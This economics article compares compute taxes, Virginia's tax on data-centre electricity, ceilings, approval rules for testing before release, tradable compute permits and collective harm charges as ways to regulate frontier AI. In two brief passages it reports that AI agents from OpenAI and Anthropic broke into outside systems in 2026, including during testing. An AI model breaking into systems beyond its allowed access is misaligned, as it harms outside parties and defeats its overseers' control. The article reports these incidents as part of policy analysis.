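Much of the debate in 2026 confused taxing compute to correct harm, which succeeds when developers change what they do, with taxing it to raise revenue, which works best when they don't. In the four-developer example, a rate of 2 raises 64. A rate of 5 raises the most revenue, 100, but each developer then uses only 5 units and welfare falls to 110, lower than with no tax.

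Korinek and Lockwood argue against taxing compute to raise revenue. They rely on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which showed that a government raising revenue should generally tax what people consume and not what businesses use in production, because taxing business inputs changes how firms make things and reduces output. Korinek and Lockwood say they do not analyse taxes meant to correct harms from AI, including existential risks, and they list taxing harmful externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory. Their argument therefore does not count against a compute tax set equal to the harm that compute does.

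The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes the two economists' comparison of a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution, and extends it to argue against people who want to slow AI down as well as those who want revenue. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, starts from the same theory but answers the revenue and Pigouvian arguments separately. He also quotes Korinek saying a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". That is a serious objection to a tax meant to fund a universal basic income, but it does not matter for one meant to reduce harm.

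A tax that raises revenue efficiently may not reduce harm. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on chip makers' monopoly profits would raise revenue efficiently because the firms would go on producing the same chips. Since production would not change, the tax would not reduce harm. A token tax that exempted businesses would also do little to correct harm, because it would not cover model training or any AI agents that companies run for themselves.

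The proposals before American politicians were mainly meant to raise money. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, paid for by technology firms. Neither would tax compute. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, did want a compute tax to change behaviour, specifically automation.

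Revenue from a compute tax could still reduce harm indirectly by paying for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Even a small tax could pay for far more testing, which would help regulators learn which developers are careful. A tax may also be easier to pass in the United States than other rules, because the budget reconciliation procedure lets the Senate approve tax laws by a simple majority.

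### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

In their July 2026 survey, Faivre and Cen list no tax specifically on compute or tokens, though some governments outside the United States charge general consumption taxes on cloud services. The closest American law they found was a Virginia tax on data-centre electricity, apparently the first of its kind in the country.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. Legislators approved it in the state budget on 22 June, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

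The National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* reports that utilities collect the tax each month and pass it to the State Corporation Commission, while operators that generate their own power pay quarterly. Wind and solar power are not exempt. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services are exempt, but the law does not distinguish AI from other computing in the remaining data centres. If the tax raises more than $600 million in a financial year, the state refunds the excess in proportion to each customer's electricity use.

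The industry reaches the $600 million limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If it used 60 billion, the state would collect $660 million and refund $60 million, so the tax would average 1 cent per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.1. The average rate would keep falling as the industry grew further beyond the limit. If each unit caused the same harm, a tax on that harm would charge the full rate on every extra unit. The National Law Review infers from the refund and the expiry date that Virginia wanted revenue to balance its budget without discouraging data centres.

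The rate is also too low to change much. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour. The tax adds 1.65 cents an hour, less than 1% of the rent. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* cites a state report that this exemption saved operators $928.6 million in the 2023 financial year, more than the new tax can raise from them in a year. Virginia has shown that a state can tax an AI input through existing utility bills, but its tax will provide little evidence about whether a higher price reduces harm.

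### How dearer compute could make AI less safe

So far the example has treated each developer's harm per unit as fixed. But developers need compute for safety work as well as for better performance, and a tax makes both more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, competing developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all.

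In the model, performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute a developer uses for performance. Safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the compute it uses for safety and *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively. The key quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it performs better.

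If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, *s*, the odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. When θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%, because the extra safety work outweighs the added danger from a more powerful system. When θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16%. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for identical rivals and found that making compute more expensive increases safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, which is 1 here. Below that value, a compute tax would make a disaster more likely.

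They also tried charging developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can spend heavily on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals. Like a subsidy, taxes of 1 on careful developers and 3 on careless ones make compute relatively cheaper for the careful ones, so in a close race even these taxes might do less good than the example suggests.

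These results are theoretical and mostly cover races between two developers, neither of which can drop out. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it is unclear which side of the dividing line real developers fall on. A tax could exempt compute used for safety, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety work.

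### Objections to a compute tax

Albrecht's most important objection is that compute may do outsiders more good than harm. When one company learns how to train models better, others can copy it, and cheaper AI may lead to inventions whose value the AI's makers don't capture. He argues that the right policy could therefore be a subsidy, though he is wary of claims about externalities in either direction and doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy well. In the four-developer example, a benefit to outsiders of 1 per unit lowers the best uniform tax from 2 to 1, and a tax of 2 then does no better than no tax. If the benefit is more than 2, a subsidy is best.

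The reply is that the benefits and the harms may come from different activities. If most of the benefits come from using AI in medicine or engineering, and the worst dangers come from frontier training, the government could subsidise those uses and still tax the training. But it would have to distinguish between the two, which a single tax on all compute does not require. Regulators know the size of the benefits no better than the size of the harms, so this objection weakens the case for a high tax rate more than the case for a low one.

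Others worry that a compute tax would hurt growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* cites official forecasts that American labour productivity will grow only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and says a tax would slow its spread, especially among small firms. The Reason Foundation adds that computing "is not a vice" like smoking, and that the costs of using less AI would far outweigh the benefits.

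A corrective tax always gives up some useful activity. In the example, the uniform tax reduces developers' private benefit by 8 and prevents harm of 16. The objection would succeed if the real loss of benefit were larger than the harm prevented, but neither organisation measures these amounts. In its article, ITIF disputes that AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base, and does not discuss accidents or misuse. Neither organisation estimates how much demand for compute would fall if its price rose, nor do Albrecht or Faivre and Cen. Claims that a tax would badly damage innovation or greatly reduce harm therefore lack a key estimate. A threshold could spare small firms, but some companies would then split up or stop growing just below it to avoid the tax.

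Relocation is a stronger objection. ITIF says AI firms are already looking to Brazil and Mexico for data-centre sites, and Albrecht expects a tax in one country to push training to Canada or the Gulf states. In the example, a developer keeps 50 without a tax and 32 with a uniform tax of 2, so it would pay up to 18 to move. A careful developer would lose only 9.5 under an individual tax, so a uniform tax gives it a stronger reason to leave.

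How much this matters depends on the harm. If a data centre moves abroad, its former neighbours no longer pay for its demands on the grid. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease could do just as much damage wherever the model was trained, and the country that lost the data centre might also lose its power to inspect it. Faivre and Cen suggest that countries could act together, or tax the use of AI, which is harder to move than its production. A tax on chips at the factory would also reach chips used abroad if it covered exports, although chip makers in other countries would gain business. A country could also return the money to developers that stay. If each received a fixed payment of 16, the tax would cost it only 2 overall, but it would still pay 2 for each extra unit. Unlike Virginia's refund, the payment must not rise with a developer's own use, because that would weaken the reason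 to cut back. Paying large sums to AI companies for staying might be hard to defend politically.

It is also hard to define which computing to tax. Albrecht asks whether a chip that renders a video game should count, and predicts that firms would relabel their work to escape a narrow tax. A broad tax on data-centre computing would be harder to avoid but would also fall on harmless users. As a compromise, Faivre and Cen propose taxing all the data-centre work of firms that market themselves as selling AI. Such firms would find it awkward to deny to the tax authorities that they sell AI while promoting it to investors.

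Finally, harm may not be proportional to compute. A thousand similar cars produce roughly a thousand times the emissions of one, which is why a tax per litre of fuel works well. But the first developer to reach a dangerous capability may create most of the risk, while those who later build similar models add much less. Suppose that in the example the leader causes harm of 5 per unit and the other three cause harm of 1. The average is still 2, but the uniform tax now removes only 57% of the loss, because the leader pays too little and the others pay too much.

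Followers can also cause harm. Each additional model can be misused or stolen, and pressure from close rivals can make the leader hurry. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. A government could charge a higher rate for models at or beyond the current frontier, but it would have to keep working out where the frontier was. If a single training run could create most of the danger, the developer would face one large decision instead of many small ones, and requiring approval before the run might work better than a price on each unit of compute.

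## When is a limit or an approval rule better than a tax?

A tax lets each developer decide how much compute to use, while a ceiling or an approval rule restricts that decision. In the four-developer example, a ceiling of 8 units per developer has the same effect as the best uniform tax, because all four developers want the same amount of compute. The choice between a tax and these rules matters when developers want different amounts or disagree with the regulator about how dangerous their models are.

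### Prices against quantities

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator that does not know firms' costs should set a price or a quantity. Suppose every developer does harm of 2 per unit of compute, but the regulator is unsure whether a developer's marginal benefit from using *x* units is 10 − *x* or 12 − *x*. With a tax of 2 per unit, the developer stops at 8 units in the first case and 10 in the second, which is best for society in both cases. A ceiling of 8 would be too strict in the second case.

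Limits work better than taxes when harm rises steeply. If the first 8 units of compute were harmless and the ninth could cause a disaster, a limit of 8 would be safe however much developers valued compute, while a tax of 2 might let a developer who valued it highly go on to 10. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises a related result of Weitzman's, that a limit is safer if cutting back costs a firm about the same for every unit, because a small mistake in the tax rate then causes a large change in what the firm does.

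The strictest proposals for AI make most sense if harm rises this steeply. The website Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a single model, and a rate limit, to prevent runaway superintelligence. It admits that some dangerous systems might still fit under the cap, but argues that rivals can verify and enforce only a hard, unambiguous limit. The draft treaty in *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would also ban developing AI systems above a set size.

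Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected in 2002 that comparisons like Weitzman's consider only simple taxes. A tax of zero on the first 8 units and a very high rate on the ninth would have the same effect as a ceiling of 8. Kang accepts this point and lets the regulator choose any price schedule. He also assumes constant harm per unit, the case where Weitzman's reasoning favours a tax. The best policy in his model is still a ceiling, because the regulator does not know which users cause the harm.

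### Why a ceiling gives the best guarantee

Kang's regulator knows the average harm per unit and how much demand varies between users, but not whether the users with the highest demand also cause the most harm. It therefore judges each policy by how it would perform under the worst distribution of harm across users that is consistent with the known average.

Regulators cannot learn how much each developer contributes to harm from any price schedule, because developers' choices show only how much they want compute. This is true even if developers know how much harm they cause.

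The regulator also cannot give the keenest developers less compute than the others, because if a large amount is worth its price to one developer, it is worth even more to a keener one. The most the regulator can do is set a ceiling, which stops keen developers from getting more than the rest.

A variation on the four-developer example shows the effect. Two keen developers now have a marginal benefit of 12 − *x*, and the other two have 8 − *x*. Harm per unit still averages 2 across the four developers, so their individual figures add up to 8, but the regulator does not know each developer's figure. The table shows welfare for three possible divisions of that total.

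| Policy | Units used by each keen and each less keen developer | One keen developer does all the harm | All four do equal harm per unit | One less keen developer does all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 12 and 8 | 112 | 128 | 144 |
| Uniform tax of 2 | 10 and 6 | 120 | 136 | 152 |
| Ceiling of 8 | 8 and 8 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The tax does badly in the first case because it also makes the less keen developers cut back, which prevents no harm. No other uniform tax guarantees more than 120. Under the ceiling, every developer uses 8 units, so total harm is 64 however that harm is divided among them.

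The ceiling leaves the less keen developers alone for a similar reason. In the worst case, all the harm comes from whoever uses the most, so restricting anyone else would reduce private benefit without reducing the worst-case harm. The same reasoning explains why the ceiling is set at 8. If the regulator raised it slightly, the two keen developers would each gain 4 per extra unit, but the worst-case harm would rise by 8, cancelling out their combined gain.

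A uniform tax is the best policy if the regulator knows that keener users do less harm per unit. Kang shows that the worst case is then that all users do equal harm per unit, and a tax equal to the average harm per unit is optimal in that case. The tax guarantees 136 in the example, and the regulator can set it without knowing demand. If keener users do more harm per unit, the ceiling remains best. The reverse holds for vaccines and other goods that benefit outsiders, where a uniform subsidy is best if the keenest users do the most good.

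It is unclear whether the AI developers who most want compute are also the ones likely to do the most harm. A company that has fallen behind may want compute badly and also cut corners on safety. But the keenest buyer could also be a market leader with a lot to lose from an accident. Kang argues that the worst case is realistic, citing alcohol, where 8% of American drinkers account for 51% of the drinks and harm rises faster than consumption. That example makes the worry reasonable, but it isn't evidence about AI companies.

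### Allowing or banning a deployment

Some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to deploy a risky system. Suppose two developers each face this decision, and deploying is worth 3 to the first and 1 to the second. If both deploy, the total harm is 4, but nobody knows how much each system contributes.

Without regulation, both developers deploy, and welfare is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. A ban also gives 0. A tax of 2, the average harm, lets only the first developer deploy. Welfare is then 3 minus that system's harm, which could be anything from 0 to 4, so welfare lies between −1 and 3. A regulator that cares only about the worst case would reject the tax and have no preference between a ban and doing nothing.

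Kang proves the corresponding result for vaccines. A regulator that doesn't know whether the people most eager to be vaccinated bring the most benefit should either require everyone to be vaccinated or not intervene, and should never offer a subsidy. By the same reasoning, a regulator dealing with harm should choose between a ban and no regulation. In the example, the ban would be better if the total harm were 5, and no regulation would be better if it were 3.

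### The case against planning for the worst

A regulator that thought every division of the harm equally likely would expect the first system to do harm of 2, and would therefore expect welfare of 1 from the tax, compared with 0 from either alternative. A regulator that plans for the worst gives up that expected gain to avoid a possible loss of 1. Its policy also changes abruptly, from no regulation when total harm is 3.9 to a ban when it is 4.1.

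In the example with keen developers, the tax beats the ceiling unless the keen pair does more than three times as much harm per unit as the others, so the ceiling's advantage depends on rather extreme possibilities. If the regulator knew that nobody's harm exceeded 3 per unit, the best ceiling would be 9 units and would guarantee 129, just above the tax's 128. Kang considers limits of this kind but thinks regulators seldom have credible information about the most harmful users.

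Kaplow and Shavell assign probabilities to the possible combinations of demand and harm, then maximise expected welfare. Kang agrees that, by that test, a well-designed price schedule usually beats a ceiling and compulsion is justified in fewer cases. The disagreement is therefore about whether a regulator can form reliable probabilities. It can collect data on individual users of cars or alcohol, but it would have little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

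Kang's regulator is certain of the average harm, which makes worst-case reasoning a less natural fit for frontier AI than it might seem. The ceiling protects against an unlucky division of a known total among developers, and a regulator that had the total wrong would set the ceiling at the wrong level. If the true average in the example were 4 per unit, a ceiling of 8 would allow harm of 128 and leave welfare at 64. Kang also warns that the results do not excuse regulators from collecting information. Learning only that keener developers were no more dangerous than the rest would raise the guarantee in the example from 128 to 136.

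### Testing before release

Developers and regulators may also disagree about how dangerous a model is, and liability does little to restrain a developer that believes its model is safe. The regulator could instead use its own estimate of expected harm to tax the developer in advance. In a preprint, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such a tax helps, but that a rule requiring tests and approval does better.

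Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to show how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

Suppose there are 100 possible users, each willing to pay 10 per period, and that the harm to outsiders is either 0 or 30 per user. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, so it expects harm of 15 per user and does not want an immediate release. The developer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model is harmful, so it expects harm of 3 per user. Under liability, it expects to keep 7 per user and releases the model to all 100 at once.

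A tax of 15 per user in the first period stops this, since the developer would lose 5 on each sale. The developer may still accept some losses to run a test, because a good result would let it sell to everyone untaxed in the second period. But it thinks a good result is 90% likely, while the regulator thinks 50%, so its optimism leads it to value the test more and run a bigger one than the regulator would want.

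How much bigger the developer's test is depends on how the chance of settling the question rises with the number of people tested. Suppose that chance is √(*n*/100) for a test of *n* people. For the regulator, the test costs 5*n* and has an expected gain of 500 × √(*n*/100), so the best size is 25 people. The developer faces the same cost but has an expected gain of 900 × √(*n*/100), so it chooses 81 people.

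| Tax per user in the first period | Test size chosen by a developer that shares the regulator's view | Test size chosen by the optimistic developer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 81 |
| 19 | about 8 | 25 |

Either tax would work if the regulator knew whether each developer was worried. But the regulator cannot observe beliefs, and any developer it asked would claim to be worried, since worried developers pay the lower rate.

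Under the two-stage rule in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator does not need to know what developers believe. It allows a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of people, 25 in this example. After the test, it compares harm and benefit again and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI system. If the test reveals nothing new, expected harm is still 15 and the system stays off the market. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the permitted one, so they all run the same test whatever they believe.

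The tax leads to the wrong size of test, but it gives the right result in the second period, because the regulator then sets it either to zero or high enough to take all the revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a more complicated tax, which confiscates the developer's revenue unless it runs a test of exactly the right size, works as well as the rule. Such a tax is effectively a limit, so their argument is against charging a flat rate per user.

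The result depends on several assumptions:

- There is only one developer, so waiting for test results does not cost it customers or a technical lead.
- Developers are never more worried than the regulator. One that was might run too small a test, and an upper limit would not correct that.
- The developer can withdraw the model and so stop the harm. If it cannot, the first decision is final and the regulator should simply allow or forbid release according to expected harm. Models that anyone can download come close to this case.
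- The regulator's own beliefs are the standard for judging welfare. If the developer is right about the risk, the rule holds back a useful product.

The model also treats harm during a test as proportional to the number of users. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during its own tests, before there were any users to count. If a system can act outside the test, the regulator would need to control where and how the test runs, as well as how many people take part.

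Limited trials have precedents. Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try out products on small groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted similar schemes, known as sandboxes. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the first release of its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of trial their model predicts, though Anthropic adopted it voluntarily.

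The case for approval is stronger when the harm could exceed what a company can pay. In an extension of the model where developer and regulator hold the same beliefs but the developer's payments cannot exceed its revenue, taxes on actual harm lead to releases that are too risky. Taxes on expected harm lead to the right final release decision but still allow tests that are too large. The two-stage rule still works. By contrast, Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two broadly agree, and courts can make developers pay.

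### Tradable permits for compute

A cap-and-trade system limits total compute and lets companies buy and sell shares of it. If a regulator issued 32 permits in the example with two keen developers, the permits would trade at a price of 2. The keen developers would hold 10 each and the others 6, as under a tax of 2. Total compute would be the same as with separate ceilings of 8, but trading would shift it towards the keenest developers, who may be the most dangerous, and the guarantee would fall from 128 back to 120.

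Kang interprets one result as support for cap-and-trade, but that result concerns a regulator who is uncertain about the costs and benefits of restricting a whole industry. In that case, the best policy fixes the industry's total. The model does not include trading between firms or differences in how much harm each firm does.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Christoph on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes weighting permits to account for those differences. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Developers that did well in independent evaluations would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

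Tradable permits weighted by harm would work as well as individual taxes if the weights were accurate. In the original four-developer example, suppose careful developers need one permit per unit of compute and careless ones need three. If the regulator issues 60 permits, they trade at a price of 1. The careful developers then pay 1 per unit and use 9 units each, and the careless ones pay 3 per unit and use 7 each. But to set those weights, the regulator has to know each developer's harm per unit, which is the information it lacks.

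If the evaluators got a weight wrong by classing one careless developer as careful, all four developers could use 10 units each with only 10 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 60 permits. There would be no shortage, so the permit price would fall to zero and the scheme's whole benefit would disappear. The same mistake under individual taxes would reduce the benefit by only 2. The regulator could limit the loss to 2 by waiting for the ratings and then issuing 48 permits, but developers would have less notice of the number.

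The European carbon market had a similar problem at first. Christoph notes that regulators issued too many permits and prices crashed, before a tighter cap revived the system. Covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall the market caused. He also accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold. He is too optimistic for now in claiming that outsiders can verify compute much as they measure emissions at a smokestack, because regulators still depend heavily on developers' own figures.

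*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes permits for the power used to run models, in order to make AI more efficient, cut emissions and help smaller companies. It leaves out training because a cap there might hold back research. These aims don't include limiting dangerous models, so the owner of a dangerous model that runs on efficient chips could have spare permits to sell. A regulator would have to measure how many operations each company performs for users and how much power each operation takes.

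Despite its name, the scheme does not fix total compute. Each company's free allowance equals its operations multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation, with an adjustment factor. If the benchmark is 0.9 units of power and two companies each perform 100 operations, each receives 90 permits. One company has inefficient chips and needs 100 permits, so it can buy the missing 10 from the other, which needs only 80. If both double their operations, the regulator doubles their permits.

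This weakens the scheme's central result, a proof in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that companies will use less compute because every operation uses up a permit they could have sold. In the proof, a company's allowance is fixed, but under the proposed formula it grows with use. If current use counted in full, a company exactly at the benchmark would receive a new permit for every permit it used, and would have no reason to cut back. Basing allowances on past use, as European regulators do, would delay this effect but not remove it.

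*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes another proposal, which would require permits earlier, before companies build anything. In this scenario, called Plan A and developed by Larsen and colleagues, countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their production of robots and compute. Companies would buy the permits at auction, and the state would share the revenue among its citizens. Evasion would be harder than under a tax on existing equipment, especially if inspectors watched the zones closely. But like a tax on chips, the permit would not affect how much or how carefully a company used its hardware afterwards.

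| Proposal | What needs a permit | What the regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Compute used in each run, and the riskiness of each developer |
| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Power used to run models | Operations performed for users, and power per operation |
| Plan A | Building compute and robots | New chips and robots, mainly inside the special zones |

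### What limits cost when they block harmless uses

A ceiling restricts harmless and harmful uses alike. In the example with keen developers, a ceiling of 8 makes each of them give up a private benefit of 8, even if their compute does no harm. A tax of 2 would make them give up benefits worth only 2, and the tax payment itself would go to the state. A ban in the two-deployment example would sacrifice a benefit of 3 if the first system turned out to be safe.

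This drawback is a good reason to use compute figures only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes risk assessments before large training runs, with authorisation only for developers that accept oversight. It says the burden should be light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

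The burden will grow if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that a model at the threshold, which then cost more than $150 million to train, would cost $1 million by 2028. Many universities and small firms could afford to train one, and they would all need approval. A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that this may be difficult.

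Suppose 20 training runs a year, each worth 3, cross a threshold, and one of them would cause harm of 40. Banning all 20 would give up 60 in value to prevent 40 in harm. If an examination costs 0.5 and always identifies the dangerous run, examining all 20 costs 10 and stopping the dangerous one loses 3, for a net gain of 27. But if cheaper computing brings 100 runs over the threshold and only one is dangerous, the examinations cost 50, more than the harm they prevent. The regulator would then need a cheaper first check or a higher threshold, though a higher threshold might let the dangerous run through.

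## Can all developers be charged for harm that nobody can trace?

An approval rule requires someone to examine each developer, whereas a collective charge requires only a figure for the total harm that all developers cause. Economists developed collective charges in the 1980s, mainly for farm pollution. The charges have worked well in laboratory tests, but governments have rarely used them. AI developers suit this approach in that they are few and large, but the worst harm they could do may be rare, delayed or too large for them to pay for, which makes the approach less suitable.

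### How a collective charge works

The reasoning began with the economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 study of teams whose employer can see their total output but not what each member contributes. If five workers share their output equally, a worker whose extra effort produces 100 receives only 20 of it, so everyone does too little. Each worker would make the right effort if they gained or lost the full 100. But the five together would then receive more than they had produced, and someone outside the team would have to make up the difference.

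Kathleen Segerson applied this to pollution in 1988, as Karp (1998) explains in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*. Each firm pays a charge on the total pollution from all firms, at a rate equal to the harm done by one more unit. A firm cannot control what the others discharge, so it can change its bill only by changing its own pollution, and it pays the full cost of each unit it adds.

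In the four-developer example, suppose each developer pays 1 for every unit of total harm above 60. Each extra unit of compute a careful developer uses adds 1 to total harm and 1 to the developer's bill, so it stops at 9 units. For a careless developer, each extra unit adds 3 to both, so it stops at 7. Total harm is then 60 and nobody pays anything. The regulator has reached the optimum without knowing which developers are careless or how much compute any of them uses.

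The charge also works alongside liability. When victims' claims had a one-in-two chance of reaching the right developer, careless developers used 8.5 units. If each developer also paid a collective charge on all harm that no court had assigned to anyone, a careless developer would expect to pay 1.5 per unit in damages and 1.5 through the charge, and would go back to using 7 units. It would gain nothing by hiding its part in an attack, because it would pay the same amount either way. Its rivals would save money by helping to trace the source.

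Like liability, a collective charge works through what developers believe about the harm they cause. If one careless developer wrongly thinks its harm is 1 per unit and uses 9 units, total harm rises to 66, and all four developers pay 6.

### Where the charge should start

The threshold of 60 is the total harm at the optimum, which a regulator without individual data can only guess. If the regulator sets the threshold at 70, developers acting independently will cause total harm of 70, because they pay nothing up to that level. With a threshold of 50, they still choose 9 and 7 units, but each pays 10. So when developers act independently, setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high.

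If the charge runs from the first unit of harm, each of the four developers pays 60, which is more than its compute is worth to it, so all of them would do better to shut down. The state would collect 240 for harm of 60. It could promise to return a fixed 60 to each developer, but Karp doubts that this promise would always be credible. If total harm fell to 40, each developer would be charged 40 and get back 60, so the state would owe each one 20.

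A high threshold can also remove the reward for safety work. The careless developer in the earlier example could cut its harm from 3 to 1 per unit by spending 1 per unit. This work leaves it 7.5 better off under a charge from the first unit of harm, but 5 worse off with a threshold of 60, because total harm is already low enough that nobody pays. If both careless developers could do this work, the right threshold would be 34. The regulator would have to lower the threshold as safety methods improved, and developers might see that as a punishment for their progress.

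### Developers that cooperate

The analysis so far assumes that each developer ignores how its choices affect the other three developers' bills. Suppose instead that the four act together to maximise their joint profit. Under a charge that applies from the first unit of harm, each extra unit costs them 4 in total. Careful developers cut back to 6 units and careless ones stop entirely. Total harm falls to 12, but welfare is 72, far below the 120 without regulation.

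Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, show how to correct for this by charging each firm in a fully cooperating group of *n* firms only 1/*n* of the usual rate. In the example, the rate would be 0.25, so the four developers' combined bills would rise by 1 for each unit of harm. That rate is too low if the developers do not cooperate.

| Charge on each developer | Units used if independent (careful, careless) | Total harm | Each pays | Units used if cooperating (careful, careless) | Total harm | Each pays |
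|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit of harm above 60 | 9, 7 | 60 | 0 | 9, 7 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 per unit from the first unit | 9, 7 | 60 | 60 | 6, 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 per unit from the first unit | 9.75, 9.25 | 75 | 18.75 | 9, 7 | 60 | 15 |

A threshold of 60 works in both cases, but only if the regulator has chosen it correctly and can measure harm exactly. Millock and Salanié prove that when the measurement contains random error, a cooperative group always pollutes less than one whose members act independently under the same charge, whatever form the charge takes. No single charge is then right for both groups, unless the regulator threatens enormous penalties that apply with a tiny probability.

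The regulator cannot solve this by offering groups a choice of rates. The regulator would like cooperative groups to take the lower rate, but they cope better with a high rate than independent groups do. Millock and Salanié show that groups will not all choose the rate meant for them if the lower rate is meant for cooperative groups.

One proposed solution is to let each group choose between a low collective charge and an ordinary individual tax with full monitoring. Cooperative groups choose the collective charge and the others choose the tax, so the state pays to monitor only the groups that don't cooperate.

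Their model assumes identical firms, and choosing between a collective charge and individual taxes is harder when firms differ. In the example, independent developers would each keep about 31 under the 0.25 charge. Individual taxes would leave a careful developer with 40.5 and a careless one with 24.5, so the careful pair would ask for individual taxes and the careless pair for the collective charge. To set individual taxes, the regulator would also need to know each developer's harm per unit, and for AI it may not be able to get this information at a reasonable cost.

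Whether AI developers would cooperate is hard to predict. Millock and Salanié describe an industrial estate in Gujarat, India, with more than 400 chemical plants, where the industry association used information, small fees and fines to make members clean up. Firms on a shared site can watch each other's discharges more easily than a distant agency can. AI developers can test each other's public models, but they cannot see each other's internal safety work, and competition law may limit their agreements on how much compute to use.

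### What happened in the laboratory

Most evidence on collective charges comes from experiments in which students play firms for money. *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality* (Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer, 2019) reports an experiment with 156 University of Delaware undergraduates in groups of six. In each round, a student chose how much to produce and whether to pay 150 experimental dollars for a technology that halved the resulting pollution. Each unit of pollution did 52 dollars of damage to others. The best outcome was 18 units of pollution per group, but with no policy, a group of students who cared only about their own profit would have produced 36.

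Every student played under four policies. The first was no regulation. The second was a collective charge, under which each student paid 52 dollars for every unit above 18. The third took the same amount out of a 400-dollar subsidy that students already received, so they could lose at most 400 dollars. The fourth did the same but exempted anyone who bought the technology.

| Policy | Average pollution per group | Share buying the technology | Share of the possible gain in welfare achieved |
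|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 2.7% | 6% |
| Collective charge | 19.5 | 8.5% | 75% |
| Loss of subsidy | 19.7 | 6.8% | 77% |
| Loss of subsidy, with exemption | 20.0 | 50.4% | 38% |

The three policies reduced pollution about equally, though all left it slightly above 18. The subsidy policy could have failed because students who had already lost the whole 400 had no reason to hold back. If everyone expected the others to pollute freely, each would do best to pollute freely too, but on average this did not happen.

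The exemption halved the gain because it encouraged an expensive way of cutting pollution. A student who bought the technology and produced at full scale caused 3 units of pollution and earned 650. The same student could have caused 3 units without it by producing less, and earned 710 if the group's total stayed at 18. The exemption appealed to students mainly because it protected them from penalties for other people's pollution, and those who had paid more in penalties in earlier rounds were more likely to buy the technology.

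An exemption for AI developers that adopt a verified safety measure could fail in the same way if the measure were expensive and did little. It could work better if the measure were cheap and effective, since the experiment's result depends on the prices it used. The exemption might also give developers a reason to let inspectors in.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), pollution was close to the best level when students could not talk to each other. Letting them talk reduced it well below that level, as the theory of cooperating firms predicts, and scaling the charge down corrected this.

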